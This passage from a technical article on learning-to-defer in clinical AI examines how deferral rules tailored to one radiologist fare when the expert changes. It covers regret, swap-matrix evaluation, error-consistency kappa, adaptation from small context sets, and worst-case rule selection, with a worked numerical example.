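| A | 60% | keep | keep | none | 0 |
| B | 20% | defer | keep | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.03 |
| C | 20% | keep | defer | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.05 |

The total of 0.08 is the difference between the best team accuracy with expert 2, 0.91, and the 0.83 that the old rule gives.

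Deferring B lowers the team from the model's own 0.86 to 0.83, so the hospital would do better with no expert at all and can recover the three points by switching deferral off. Keeping C leaves the team no worse than the model alone, but the hospital misses a gain of five points. To get that gain, it has to find out that expert 2 is good at C, which it can't learn from his routine work because the old rule never sends him a case from C.

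Regret differs from the drop in team accuracy that staff would notice. With expert 1, the team was right on 90% of cases. When expert 2 takes over, accuracy falls seven points to 83%, but the regret is eight points because the best rule for expert 2 would reach 91%. If expert 3 (65% accurate on every group) takes over instead, accuracy falls six points to 84%, but the regret is only two points. Refitting the rule can recover only the regret. The other four points are lost because no rule can do better than 86% with expert 3.

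A difference between two experts matters only where the model's accuracy lies between theirs. If expert 2 were right on 50% of group A instead of 90%, the regret would still be 0.08, because the model keeps A either way. On B, the model's 75% lies between expert 1's 95% and expert 2's 60%, so the best decision changes from deferring to keeping the cases. If the old rule was the best one for expert 1, the regret can't exceed the share of cases on which the two experts' best rules differ, multiplied by the experts' average difference in accuracy on those cases. Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

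### A test that holds out whole experts

The usual way to test a deferral rule is to fit it on some of an expert's cases and score it on others. This estimates how well the rule will do on new cases with the same expert. To estimate how well it will do with a new expert, the hospital has to keep all of that expert's decisions out of the fitting, including the choice of thresholds and of when to stop training.

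With several experts available, a hospital can test every possible swap:

1. Every expert reads the same cases with reference labels, including cases that the current rule would keep.
2. The hospital divides the cases into sets for fitting, tuning and testing.
3. For each expert i, it fits and tunes a rule on that expert's decisions alone.
4. It applies each rule to the test cases and, wherever the rule defers, looks up the decision of each expert j.
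5. It scores the confidence rule and the model alone on the same test cases.

The results form a swap matrix, with a row for each rule and a column for each expert. For the three experts in the running example, it looks like this, with regret in percentage points in brackets:

| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to expert 1 (defers B) | 90% (0) | 83% (8) | 84% (2) |
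| Fitted to expert 2 (defers C) | 84% (6) | 91% (0) | 85% (1) |
| Fitted to expert 3 (defers nothing) | 86% (4) | 86% (5) | 86% (0) |
| Confidence threshold of 0.85 | 88% (2) | 88% (3) | 83% (3) |
| Model alone | 86% (4) | 86% (5) | 86% (0) |

When each tailored rule works with its own expert, average team accuracy is 89.0%. Over the six swaps, where each rule works with a different expert, the average falls to 84.7%, below the 86.3% for the confidence threshold and the 86.0% for the model alone. An ordinary test would have produced only the 89.0%, because it uses new cases but keeps the same expert.

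The worst entry needs both accuracy and regret. Expert 1's rule and the confidence threshold each have a lowest accuracy of 83%, but the regret there is eight points for expert 1's rule and three for the threshold. The threshold's accuracy falls that low because expert 3 is weak everywhere, whereas expert 1's rule falls that low with a good expert.

The confidence rule should get the same test, because its threshold can also be tuned to one person. The best threshold is 0.85 when tuned on expert 1 and 0.72 when tuned on expert 2. At 0.72 the rule defers only C, just as expert 2's tailored rule does. A department with a fixed number of reading hours can avoid tuning the threshold to one expert by comparing all the rules at one deferral rate, set in advance.

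If the reference label is a consensus, the hospital should recompute it without the expert being tested. A hospital that plans to fit one rule to its whole staff needs a slightly different test. It should leave out one expert, fit the rule to everyone else, and score the rule with the expert it left out.

Having everyone read every case is expensive. If the hospital instead assigns each case to one reader at random, it can still estimate an entry by testing rule i on the cases expert j read. With ten experts and 5,000 test cases, each expert reads about 500. The rules can also be learned from such data. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) fit one model of the whole team's errors from a single decision per case, with the expert's identity as an input.

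Chance can make the worst entry look worse than it is. Ten experts give 90 swaps. If all 90 had the same true accuracy and each estimate had an independent standard error of two points, the lowest estimate would typically be about five points below the average. The hospital should therefore check the worst pair on fresh cases before acting on it. The average is limited by the number of experts. Four experts give twelve swaps, but testing those four on more cases won't show what a fifth would be like.

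Simulated experts are of little use for this test, because whoever writes the simulation decides how much the experts' errors overlap. Alves and colleagues simulated nine fraud analysts, citing a lack of sizeable public datasets with several people's decisions. They made the analysts' errors depend on many features of a case, which is more realistic than an expert who knows five classes and guesses the rest, but they still had to assume the overlap. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) collected real labels for offensive language and recorded which anonymous crowdworker gave each one. Many crowdsourced datasets leave out this link between worker and label, and without it nobody can fit a rule to one worker and test it on another.

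### Measuring shared errors

Even without a model or a deferral rule, a hospital can compare two experts' errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, then correct for the agreement expected by chance. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

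expected = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

The correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 means the two observers err on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. A negative κ means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

Experts 1 and 2 are each right on 85% of cases, so their expected agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Suppose that within each group the two experts err independently. They then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases in group A, and on 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59% in groups B and C. Over all cases the observed agreement is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.728, and κ is (0.728 − 0.745) / 0.255 = −0.07.

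Suppose that expert 4 has the same accuracy as expert 1 in every group. Expert 1's rule is then also the best rule for expert 4, so nothing is lost in the swap. Yet their observed agreement is only 0.777, which gives a κ of 0.13, because most of their errors are slips on individual images that the group doesn't predict, and the two experts don't make the same slips.

A low κ is therefore weak evidence that a tailored rule will fail with a new expert. A high κ is more informative because, if the old rule was the best one for the first expert, the regret can't exceed the share of cases on which exactly one of the two experts is right. If that share is 3%, the regret is at most 3%.

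κ is also hard to estimate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 cases, the 95% interval for κ still spans about 0.2. That is roughly the whole distance between expert 2, with whom expert 1's rule loses eight points, and expert 4, with whom it loses none. They recommend at least 1,000 cases and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, because κ becomes unstable when errors are rare. Many medical readers are more accurate than that.

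According to Klein and colleagues, two equally accurate observers would have a κ of 0.3 if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 30% of cases and was independent on the rest. κ can't be interpreted this way when the observers' accuracies differ. If one radiologist is right on 95% of cases and another on 75%, κ can't exceed 0.27, even if the better one errs only where the other does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement reported between people and neural networks to such differences in accuracy.

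Medical studies often report a different kappa, which measures whether two readers give the same label. If there are two possible labels, each correct for half the cases, and errors are equally likely on both, chance agreement is 50%. Experts 1 and 2 would then have a label kappa of (0.728 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. This is usually described as moderate agreement, but they agree mainly because both are usually right, and their errors overlap slightly less than they would by chance.

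### Do people fail on the same cases?

Geirhos and colleagues had ten people sort 1,280 images into sixteen categories. Each image combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and people saw it for a fifth of a second. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard neural network. Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for a larger set of such comparisons, with 52 networks and several kinds of image distortion, and confirmed that people agree with each other more than with networks.

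In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-16H, the set of noisy photographs used in the 2023 benchmark. After controlling for the true label, they estimated that two judges' underlying scores for each label had a correlation of about 0.7 when both judges were people and about 0.4 when one was a person and the other a network.

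These results are encouraging for tailored rules. A rule fitted to one person reflects both that person's own advantages over the model and advantages that people generally share. The shared part should still apply when the expert changes. But the ImageNet-16H data can't show how much of a rule is shared, because each participant judged too few images. Steyvers and colleagues therefore used one set of parameters for everyone, which leaves out individual differences.

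The CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu, Wei and colleagues has a similar limit, because its three sets of human labels are crowdsourced and comparing them doesn't show how two individual people differ. The sets sometimes contained different mistakes, while the thirteen classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another. People did worse on images that divided annotators, so they seem to find the same photographs hard.

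Radiologists' errors might overlap less than those of people sorting photographs, since radiologists differ in training and experience. Studies of double reading give some indication, because a second reader should catch many of the first reader's misses if the two miss cancers independently, and few if they miss the same ones.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared single and double reading by eight screening radiologists. The review *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* describes a Dutch study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays. The last two columns below follow from the published detection rates, on the assumption that both readers find the same share of cancers:

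| Share of cancers found | One reader | Two readers | Two readers if misses were independent | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% | 0.41 |

For the chest X-rays, two readers agreed on 74% of cancers, with 54% missed by both and 20% found by both. Independent readers would have agreed on 56%, so κ is (0.74 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.41. Their false alarms also overlapped. Adding the second reader reduced the share of healthy patients cleared from 92% to 87%, which implies a κ of about 0.3.

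The figure for mammograms is probably too high. The two readers settled disagreements by discussion, which can overrule a correct finding. The rates also count cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which may have left no visible sign on the image. Even so, when one reader misses a cancer, the other usually seems to miss it too, so a rule that keeps such cases away from one radiologist would be right to keep them away from her successor.

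A study with many more readers also suggests that experts' errors only partly overlap. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of women with cancer and 34% of those without. If five such readers erred independently, a majority vote would recall 91% and 21%. Real groups of five did worse. With false alarms held near 34%, they recalled 86% of the cancers, and with detection held near 76%, they still had 23% false alarms. They outperformed their own best member, which would be impossible if everyone made the same errors. Wolf and colleagues think that differences in skill with particular types of case probably contributed. Those are the differences that make a tailored rule fail when the expert changes, but the study didn't measure them separately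 from random slips.

Experts also differ in how often they err. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a lung screening trial in which four radiologists reading alone found between 62.2% and 89.2% of the nodules. A hospital that replaced the best of them with the worst would lose accuracy under any deferral rule, and a rule fitted to the best would probably defer to the replacement too often. This could happen even without different blind spots, since the less accurate reader might miss everything the better one misses, and more. The mammography study suggests that its readers differed partly in this way, because two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

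On some tasks, readers may differ because they use different definitions. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays. Label kappa was 0.60 for lung lesions and 0.44 for lung opacity, and the paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous labels. If one radiologist tends to call faint shadows opacities and her replacement doesn't, they will disagree with the reference label on different images, and a rule fitted to her could defer to him on the images he gets wrong. Replacing the expert should be safer for findings with sharper definitions.

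Some of the disagreement between two experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency from one day to another. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a dataset of pathologists examining tissue slides, includes 70 repeat readings by eight participants, and some of the diagnoses changed. A hospital can use repeat readings to set a ceiling for κ. If two experts overlap about as much as one expert does with her own earlier readings, there is little sign of a difference between them that a rule could have learned.

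A hospital is unlikely to find these figures for its own staff in published work. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require measuring whether clinician and model err on the same cases. The paper proposes an audit in which both decide the same cases and the hospital checks their decisions against a reference standard. If two or more clinicians read each case, the same data will also fill in the swap matrix.

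## Adapting to a new expert from a few of their decisions

Refitting a tailored rule after a change of staff may require hundreds of readings from the new expert. Tailor and colleagues avoid this by giving the rule a description of the expert on duty along with the image, so a single trained system can send group B to expert 1 and group C to expert 2.

Tailor and colleagues derive the description from a context set, a small set of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. They use this instead of a list of facts about the doctor, such as years of practice, certifications and the quality of past diagnoses, because the designer would need to know in advance which facts predict errors. A radiologist could produce a context set by reading a few old images before her shift.

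### What it is worth to know who is on duty

Suppose experts 1 and 2 share the rota equally and the system doesn't know which of them is working. Its best option is to treat every case as going to the marginal expert, the average of the two. This average expert is 77.5% accurate on both B and C, which beats the model on those groups but not on A. The system therefore defers B and C, as it would with a confidence threshold of 0.85, and reaches the same team accuracy, 0.88.

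If the system knows who is on duty, it reaches 0.90 with expert 1 and 0.91 with expert 2, an average of 0.905. That is 2.5 points more than the marginal rule, and the radiologist reads 20% of the images instead of 40%. For each kind of case, the gain is

value of knowing = average over experts of max(a, e) − max(a, average e)

where a is the model's accuracy and e is the expert's.

| Group | Knowing who is on duty | Marginal rule | Gain in the group | Gain over all cases |
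|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| B | (95% + 75%) / 2 = 85% | 77.5% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| C | (70% + 95%) / 2 = 82.5% | 77.5% | 5 points | 1 point |

As with the loss from a swap, only groups where the model's accuracy lies between the experts' accuracies contribute, so group A adds nothing. The 2.5 points are an upper limit, because a context set gives only an estimate of who is on duty.

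### Using a context set

Tailor and colleagues take the loss with an extra "defer" class and sum it over several training experts. The label scores depend only on the image, while the "defer" score also depends on the description of the expert. The experts don't all need to have read the same training images.

Their baseline is a marginal rule that doesn't use the description. Its loss uses the share of training experts who got a record right instead of a single expert's right-or-wrong result. They compare this baseline with two ways of adapting to a new expert.

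Fine-tuning starts with the marginal rule and takes a few training steps on the new expert's context set. In the experiments, Tailor and colleagues froze most of the network and updated only the final layers of the classifier and the deferral rule, for 1 to 20 steps. Because this changes the classifier's final layer, adapting to a new expert can also change the model's standalone accuracy. A more elaborate version that simulates the fine-tuning during training made it hard to balance the classifier against the deferral rule.

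The other method trains a second network, the encoder, to summarise a context set. It converts each context case (the image's features, the correct label and the expert's decision) into a list of numbers, then averages the lists. The deferral rule uses this average as its description of the expert. When a new radiologist arrives, the system runs her context set through the encoder, with no further training.

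A plain average gives every context case the same weight, so Tailor and colleagues also tried attention, which gives more weight to context cases that resemble the case at hand. If the new image shows a car, the encoder relies mainly on the expert's record with cars. In the running example, the encoder would handle a case from group B by relying mostly on her readings from B, which are what the deferral decision depends on.

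Fine-tuning to a new expert takes roughly 0.4 seconds, so a hospital where the radiologist changes once a shift can ignore the encoder's speed advantage. In a test on 5,000 images, fine-tuning took 248 seconds in total, compared with about 15 for the encoder, because the expert changed every eight images and fine-tuning had to run 625 times.

### Tests with simulated newcomers

Tailor and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. They simulated ten experts for training, then replaced five of them with new ones for testing. Each test case went to one expert picked at random. The context sets contained 50 cases for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions.

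Each expert always recognised one class, or five of the 43 classes in the traffic-sign task. On every other class, the expert was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. The experts were therefore narrow specialists when p was 0.1 and became nearly identical generalists as it rose to 0.95.

At p = 0.1, both adaptive methods chose better cases to defer than the marginal rule did, which raised team accuracy. The encoder gained more than fine-tuning did. Both methods' lead over the marginal rule shrank as p increased. The formula for the value of knowing the expert predicts this, because there is little to learn about an individual when experts are nearly identical.

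The setting with p = 0.1 strongly favours adaptation. Averaged over all specialties, a CIFAR-10 expert is right less than 30% of the time on every class, so a marginal rule gains almost nothing by deferring. An adaptive rule can use the context set to identify the one class on which the expert is perfect. Real radiologists aren't close to either extreme, and the average radiologist is usually worth consulting.

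The encoder was also less reliable when Tailor and colleagues limited the share of cases the system could defer. On traffic signs and skin lesions, it stayed competitive with the marginal rule across these limits only when the experts were highly diverse. Fine-tuning was competitive at all three levels of diversity they reported. This matters because a department with fixed reading hours may not be able to use the deferral rate the encoder was trained to produce.

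Attention helped most when an expert's skill varied among cases with the same label. Tailor and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones and had the model predict only the broad class. Each expert reliably recognised three of the five narrow classes within each of four broad ones. With context sets of 100 cases, the encoder with attention did better than the plain encoder, and much better than fine-tuning. Similarly, a radiologist's skill differs between groups B and C even though the possible labels are the same.

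If a new expert has no context set, a fine-tuned system can keep using the marginal rule. The encoder has no such default, because it was never trained on an empty context set. When Tailor and colleagues gave it a row of zeros instead, coverage was nearly 99%, meaning the system deferred almost nothing. They describe this as safe behaviour when the system has no information about the expert.

Whether keeping almost every case is also good behaviour depends on the expert. The paper's appendix gives p = 0.95 for this test and describes it as the most diverse setting, but by the paper's definition 0.95 produces nearly identical experts who are right at least 95% of the time on every class, and never consulting them would be a waste. If the intended value was 0.1, keeping almost every case was sensible. In the running example, keeping everything gives 86%, while the marginal rule gives 88% with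 expert 1 or 2 and 83% with expert 3, so the better default depends on how weak a new expert might be.

### Estimating skill by counting

In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) replace the learned summary with a count of the expert's right answers. They are concerned that an encoder trained on one population of experts may misrepresent an expert whose strengths are unlike those of anyone in it.

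For each label, they count how many of the expert's n context decisions were right and call this number t. Before any decisions, they treat every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After the count, the expert's accuracy follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, with

mean = (1 + t) / (2 + n)

variance = (1 + t)(1 + n − t) / ((2 + n)² (3 + n))

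The same formulas work for the groups in the running example. Suppose a new radiologist reads ten cases from group B and gets nine right. Her estimated accuracy is 10 / 12 = 0.83, a little below the raw 0.90 because the starting assumption pulls small samples towards one half. The standard deviation is 0.10. The chance that she is really better than the model, which is right on 75% of group B, is

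1 − (11 × 0.75¹⁰ × 0.25 + 0.75¹¹) = 0.80

So there is about a one in five chance that deferring group B to her is a mistake. The hospital should still defer group B if it wants the highest expected accuracy and there is no penalty for deferring, because expected accuracy depends only on the mean, and 0.83 is higher than 0.75.

A random context set of 50 cases would contain about 30 from group A and 10 each from B and C. Suppose the hospital defers a group whenever the estimated mean is at least the model's accuracy. The expert then needs eight right out of ten on B or C, and all 30 on A. Averaging over the possible context sets gives the following team accuracies:

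| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule for experts 1 and 2 | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Counting right answers on 50 cases | 89.5% | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| Exact knowledge of the expert | 90% | 91% | 86% |

For experts 1 and 2, fifty readings recover about three quarters of the 2.5 points. The most common serious mistake, which happens in 17% of context sets, is deferring a group to an expert who reads only 60% of its images correctly. Counting also helps with expert 3, who was not in the population the marginal rule was based on. The calculation still assumes that the hospital knows each image's group and the model's accuracy on that group.

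An expert can also state how accurate they think they are. Strong and colleagues convert the claimed accuracy and the expert's degree of confidence into a starting distribution. At the strength they recommend, a fully confident claim counts as much as eight earlier readings. If expert 1 claims 95% on group B, the system's estimate of her accuracy starts at 0.86, and it defers group B to her from the first image. But if expert 2 makes the same claim, he needs only seven correct readings out of ten, instead of eight, for the system to send him group B. This raises his chance of reaching the threshold from 17% to 38%.

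Strong and colleagues also derive the number of readings that guarantees finding an expert's best label. With K labels, a gap Δ between the expert's best and second-best accuracy, and an allowed failure probability δ, it is enough for each label to have

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2(Δ/2)²)

readings. With seven labels and a 5% failure probability, a gap of 80 points requires 18 readings per label. A gap of 20 points requires 282 per label, or nearly 2,000 in total. The guarantee is therefore practical for the kind of specialist that researchers simulate, and of little use for doctors whose best and second-best findings are close.

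### Counting by label can hide what matters

The group of a case in the running example is visible from the image, but Strong and colleagues count by correct label, which the system doesn't know when it has to decide. If an expert's accuracy depends only on the correct label, then

e(x) = sum over labels of (chance that the label is correct) × (expert's accuracy on that label)

A designer could calculate this directly from the classifier's probabilities and the counts, provided the classifier is calibrated.

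The counts can describe a specialist well when there are many labels, such as types of skin lesion, but they may miss the difference between experts when there are only two. Suppose groups A, B and C all contain the same mix of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and each expert errs equally often on both labels. Experts 1 and 2 are then both right on 85% of pneumonia cases and 85% of healthy ones. Their counts look the same, so no rule based on the counts could send group B to one expert and group C to the other. The hospital would have to count by group, or use an encoder that compares images.

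*No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses counts differently. Its system defers whenever the model's set of plausible labels contains more than one, then picks an expert for the case. It scores each expert using only the cases in their assessment set where both the correct label and the expert's answer are among the plausible labels. For example, if the plausible labels are two types of lesion, an expert's record on other types does not affect the score.

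The score can overstate an expert's accuracy because it drops cases where her answer fell outside the plausible set. Suppose that on ten relevant cases she gives six right answers, one wrong answer within the set and three outside it. Her score is 6/7, or 86%, although she was right on 60%. The method uses the score only to choose between experts, so with one radiologist on duty, it makes the same deferral decisions whoever she is. It suits a department where several experts are available at once, perhaps with some joining or leaving over time, a setting that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also studies.

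### Roles instead of class names

After counting, Strong and colleagues have a mean and a variance for every label. If they passed these numbers to the deferral rule in a fixed order, the rule might learn shortcuts tied to particular labels. Suppose every training expert specialises in one of labels 1 to 5, and a new expert is excellent at label 7. Training would have included no example in which a high number in the seventh position was a reason to defer.

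Their rule instead receives six numbers that describe two roles, the label the model thinks most likely and the label the expert is best at:

- the model's confidence in its own top label
- the model's confidence in the expert's best label
- the mean and variance of the expert's accuracy on the model's top label
- the mean and variance of the expert's accuracy on their best label

For example, the model might give a skin lesion a 60% chance of being a harmless mole and a 30% chance of being melanoma. The expert's estimated accuracy is 0.70 on moles and 0.90 on melanoma, the label she is best at. The rule receives these four numbers and the two variances. Swapping the names "mole" and "melanoma" throughout the data would change neither the six numbers nor the decision, so what the rule learns about a melanoma specialist also applies to a specialist in any other lesion.

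Strong and colleagues call this rule "expert-agnostic" because its logic isn't tied to particular experts or the names of their specialties. The term is misleading when the rule is compared with confidence deferral, which uses no information about the expert. Their rule needs a context set or a self-assessment, and its decisions change depending on which expert is on duty.

People tend to find the same cases hard, but hiding the names of the labels stops the rule from learning that most radiologists do badly on a particular finding. A hospital could restore this knowledge by using its staff's average accuracy on each label as the starting distribution. Before a newcomer has made any decisions, the estimates would then describe the marginal expert, and each of the newcomer's readings would move them towards that person's own accuracy.

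The approach also needs less expert data for training. Tailor and colleagues' training loss uses experts' decisions on the training images, whereas Strong and colleagues need decisions only for the context sets. For example, each expert supplied only 120 decisions for a blood-cell dataset with 11,959 training images, according to Paper Notes' *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a summary of the later version of the work.

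According to the summary, the training loss rewards deferral on a record only if its correct label is the expert's estimated best one. The reward is the estimated accuracy minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so a few lucky answers count for less. If the expert got nine out of ten right and the multiple were one, the reward would be 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73. This probably suits specialists better than generalists, because even if an expert is excellent at five labels, the loss rewards deferral on only one of them.

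### Experts unlike those in training

In the 2025 version of their paper, Strong and colleagues tested the method on skin lesions, blood cells, retinal scans and liver tumours. They report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods with experts who weren't in the training data. The 28% figure is the best result among several settings, and could mean a rise from 50% to 64%.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, renames the method Identity-Free Deferral. It proves that consistently renaming the labels leaves the rule's decisions unchanged, and that standard population encoders generally lack this property. It also adds a test with real annotators on ImageNet-16H, the set of noisy photographs.

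The table below compares it with the better of two versions of Tailor and colleagues' encoder. The medical results come from Paper Notes, and the photograph results come from two online Wizwand tables, *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* and *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*. Each score summarises team accuracy over a whole range of deferral rates, including rates that no hospital would choose, so it isn't comparable with the team accuracies given earlier.

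| Task | Similar experts: identity-free | Similar experts: encoder | Unfamiliar experts: identity-free | Unfamiliar experts: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, simulated experts | 80 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Blood cells, simulated experts | 81 | 78 | 80 | 74 |
| Photographs, noise level 95, people | 76 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| Photographs, noise level 110, people | 72 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Photographs, noise level 125, people | 64 | 62 | 66 | 63 |

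With simulated experts whose accuracy varied sharply between classes, the identity-free rule's lead grows from 2 or 3 points to 4 or 6 when the new experts are unlike those in training. Paper Notes reports that all the methods performed similarly with experts whose accuracy varied less between classes.

With people, the lead is 1 to 3 points for similar experts and 2 or 3 for unfamiliar ones, so it hardly depends on familiarity. The theory assumes that experts have the same pattern of skill but on different labels, and real annotators may not differ in that way. Steyvers and colleagues could not model individuals because there were too few images per participant, which also makes any result about adapting to those individuals uncertain.

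Wizwand also lists a rule fitted to a fixed set of experts. With experts similar to those in training, it scores 66, 62 and 54 at the three noise levels, ten points below the identity-free rule each time. Part of that gap may come from the damage that multi-expert losses do to the classifier. Neither of Wizwand's tables includes a confidence threshold, so they can't show whether adapting to these annotators works better than ignoring them.

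### When every expert has made only a few decisions

A context set is small, but training an encoder as Tailor and colleagues do takes many decisions from the training experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduce this number by generating most of them artificially.

They first train an image network on reference labels and freeze it. A second network then learns from a few decisions per expert to predict whether an expert will be right on a given image. It also trains on images the expert never read. When its confidence in a prediction for a lightly altered copy of such an image is at least 95%, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. The second network then fills in every expert's missing decisions, and Tailor and colleagues' system trains on the completed data.

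The ten simulated experts each knew eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, or 34 of 43 types of traffic sign. They were always wrong on the rest. The test used five of these experts and five new ones, with context sets of 50 cases. With 100 real decisions per expert, or 86 for traffic signs, team accuracy was:

| Method | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
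|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Marginal rule | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% | 85.8% | 91.6% |
| Encoder | 93.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| Encoder with attention | 93.1% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

The encoder beat the marginal rule by 1.4 points on clothing, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on traffic signs. On the last two tasks, most of the improvement over the classifier came from deferring at all, and adapting to the individual expert added less. Ramgolam and colleagues chose a weak classifier so that deferral would matter.

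They also varied the experts' strength on CIFAR-10. The figures are changes in percentage points from the classifier's 76.3%:

| Classes the expert knows | Marginal rule | Fine-tuning | Encoder | Encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

Adaptation made the biggest difference with the weaker experts. When they knew five classes, it determined whether deferral helped or hurt. Every system did worse than the classifier alone with experts who knew only two, although a rule that never deferred would have matched it. The table doesn't show whether the loss came from deferring the wrong cases or from damage to the classifier during training. Fine-tuning on 50 cases barely changed the marginal rule's result at any level of expert strength, so a hospital that expects weak newcomers shouldn't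 rely on fine-tuning to correct a rule that defers too much.

The method depends on experts being consistent. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that it needs a clean initial set, in which an expert is either always right or always wrong on a given type of image, and that a little noise in this set can do disproportionate harm. Their simulated experts are built to meet this condition. Expert 1 doesn't meet it, because she is right on 90% of group A and nothing in the image predicts her errors there. A simple count of right answers may be safer for someone like her, since it treats occasional errors as part of her accuracy.

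## Choosing a rule by its worst case over possible experts

Adapting to a new expert requires some of that expert's decisions. A hospital that has none yet, or doesn't know who will be on duty, still needs a deferral rule. The marginal rule treats the newcomer as an average of known experts. A more cautious hospital could list the experts it might get and choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across them.

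No published deferral method appears to choose its rule by the worst case over a set of possible experts. Work on robust deferral has mostly addressed other risks. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, describes defences against attackers who try to redirect cases to weaker experts, and lists experts who join and leave the pool as ongoing work. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) has a variant for changes in the cases. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, do optimise for a worst case, but over the unrecorded information behind experts' past decisions. The methods below apply standard robust optimisation to deferral, and most of the evidence on them comes from other problems.

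### Three objectives

The uncertainty set U contains the experts the hospital wants to be prepared for, each described by an accuracy function e(x). T(r, e) is the team accuracy of rule r with expert e, and T*(e) is the best team accuracy any rule could reach with that expert.

The minimax rule makes the highest possible error rate as low as it can, which is the same as making the lowest team accuracy as high as it can:

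choose r to maximise [minimum over e in U of T(r, e)]

The minimax-regret rule makes the largest regret as small as it can:

choose r to minimise [maximum over e in U of (T*(e) − T(r, e))]

The distributionally robust rule is for a hospital that knows its experts but not how often each will be on duty. Let λ_j be the share of cases that arrive while expert j is on duty, and let Λ be the collection of shares the hospital considers possible:

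choose r to maximise [minimum over λ in Λ of (sum over experts of λ_j · T(r, e_j))]

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, use this kind of objective to train one model on data from many phones when nobody knows which mix of users it will serve. If Λ contains a single set of shares, the objective gives the marginal rule with those shares. If Λ contains every possible set of shares, it gives the minimax rule, because the average is lowest when one expert gets all the cases.

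*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) traces minimax regret to Wald, Savage and Manski, and notes that researchers know the exact rule in very few examples. The running example can be solved by hand because three groups, each kept or deferred, give only eight rules.

### The worst expert or the worst accuracy in each group

Suppose the hospital expects either expert 1 or expert 2. The simplest way to be cautious is to take the lower of the two experts' accuracies in each group, which gives 90% on A, 60% on B and 60% on C. The model is more accurate in all three groups, so the minimax rule never defers and team accuracy is 0.86.

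Those three numbers describe a person who is as weak as expert 2 on B and as weak as expert 1 on C. With such a person, deferring B and C would give 0.57 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.81. But neither expert is weak on both groups. A joint uncertainty set keeps each expert's accuracies together, and the hospital then compares the rules with the two actual people:

| Deferred groups | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Lowest accuracy | Largest regret |
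|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 86% | 86% | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 83% | 83% | 8 points |
| C | 84% | 91% | 84% | 6 points |
| B and C | 88% | 88% | 88% | 3 points |

Rules that also defer A do worse with both experts. The minimax rule now defers B and C, with an accuracy of 0.88. If the hospital uses the separate set, it loses two points of accuracy because it prepares for an expert who isn't on its list.

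A confidence threshold of 0.85 gives the same rule without any extra training, although the hospital needs the experts' readings to know that.

### Regret and weak experts

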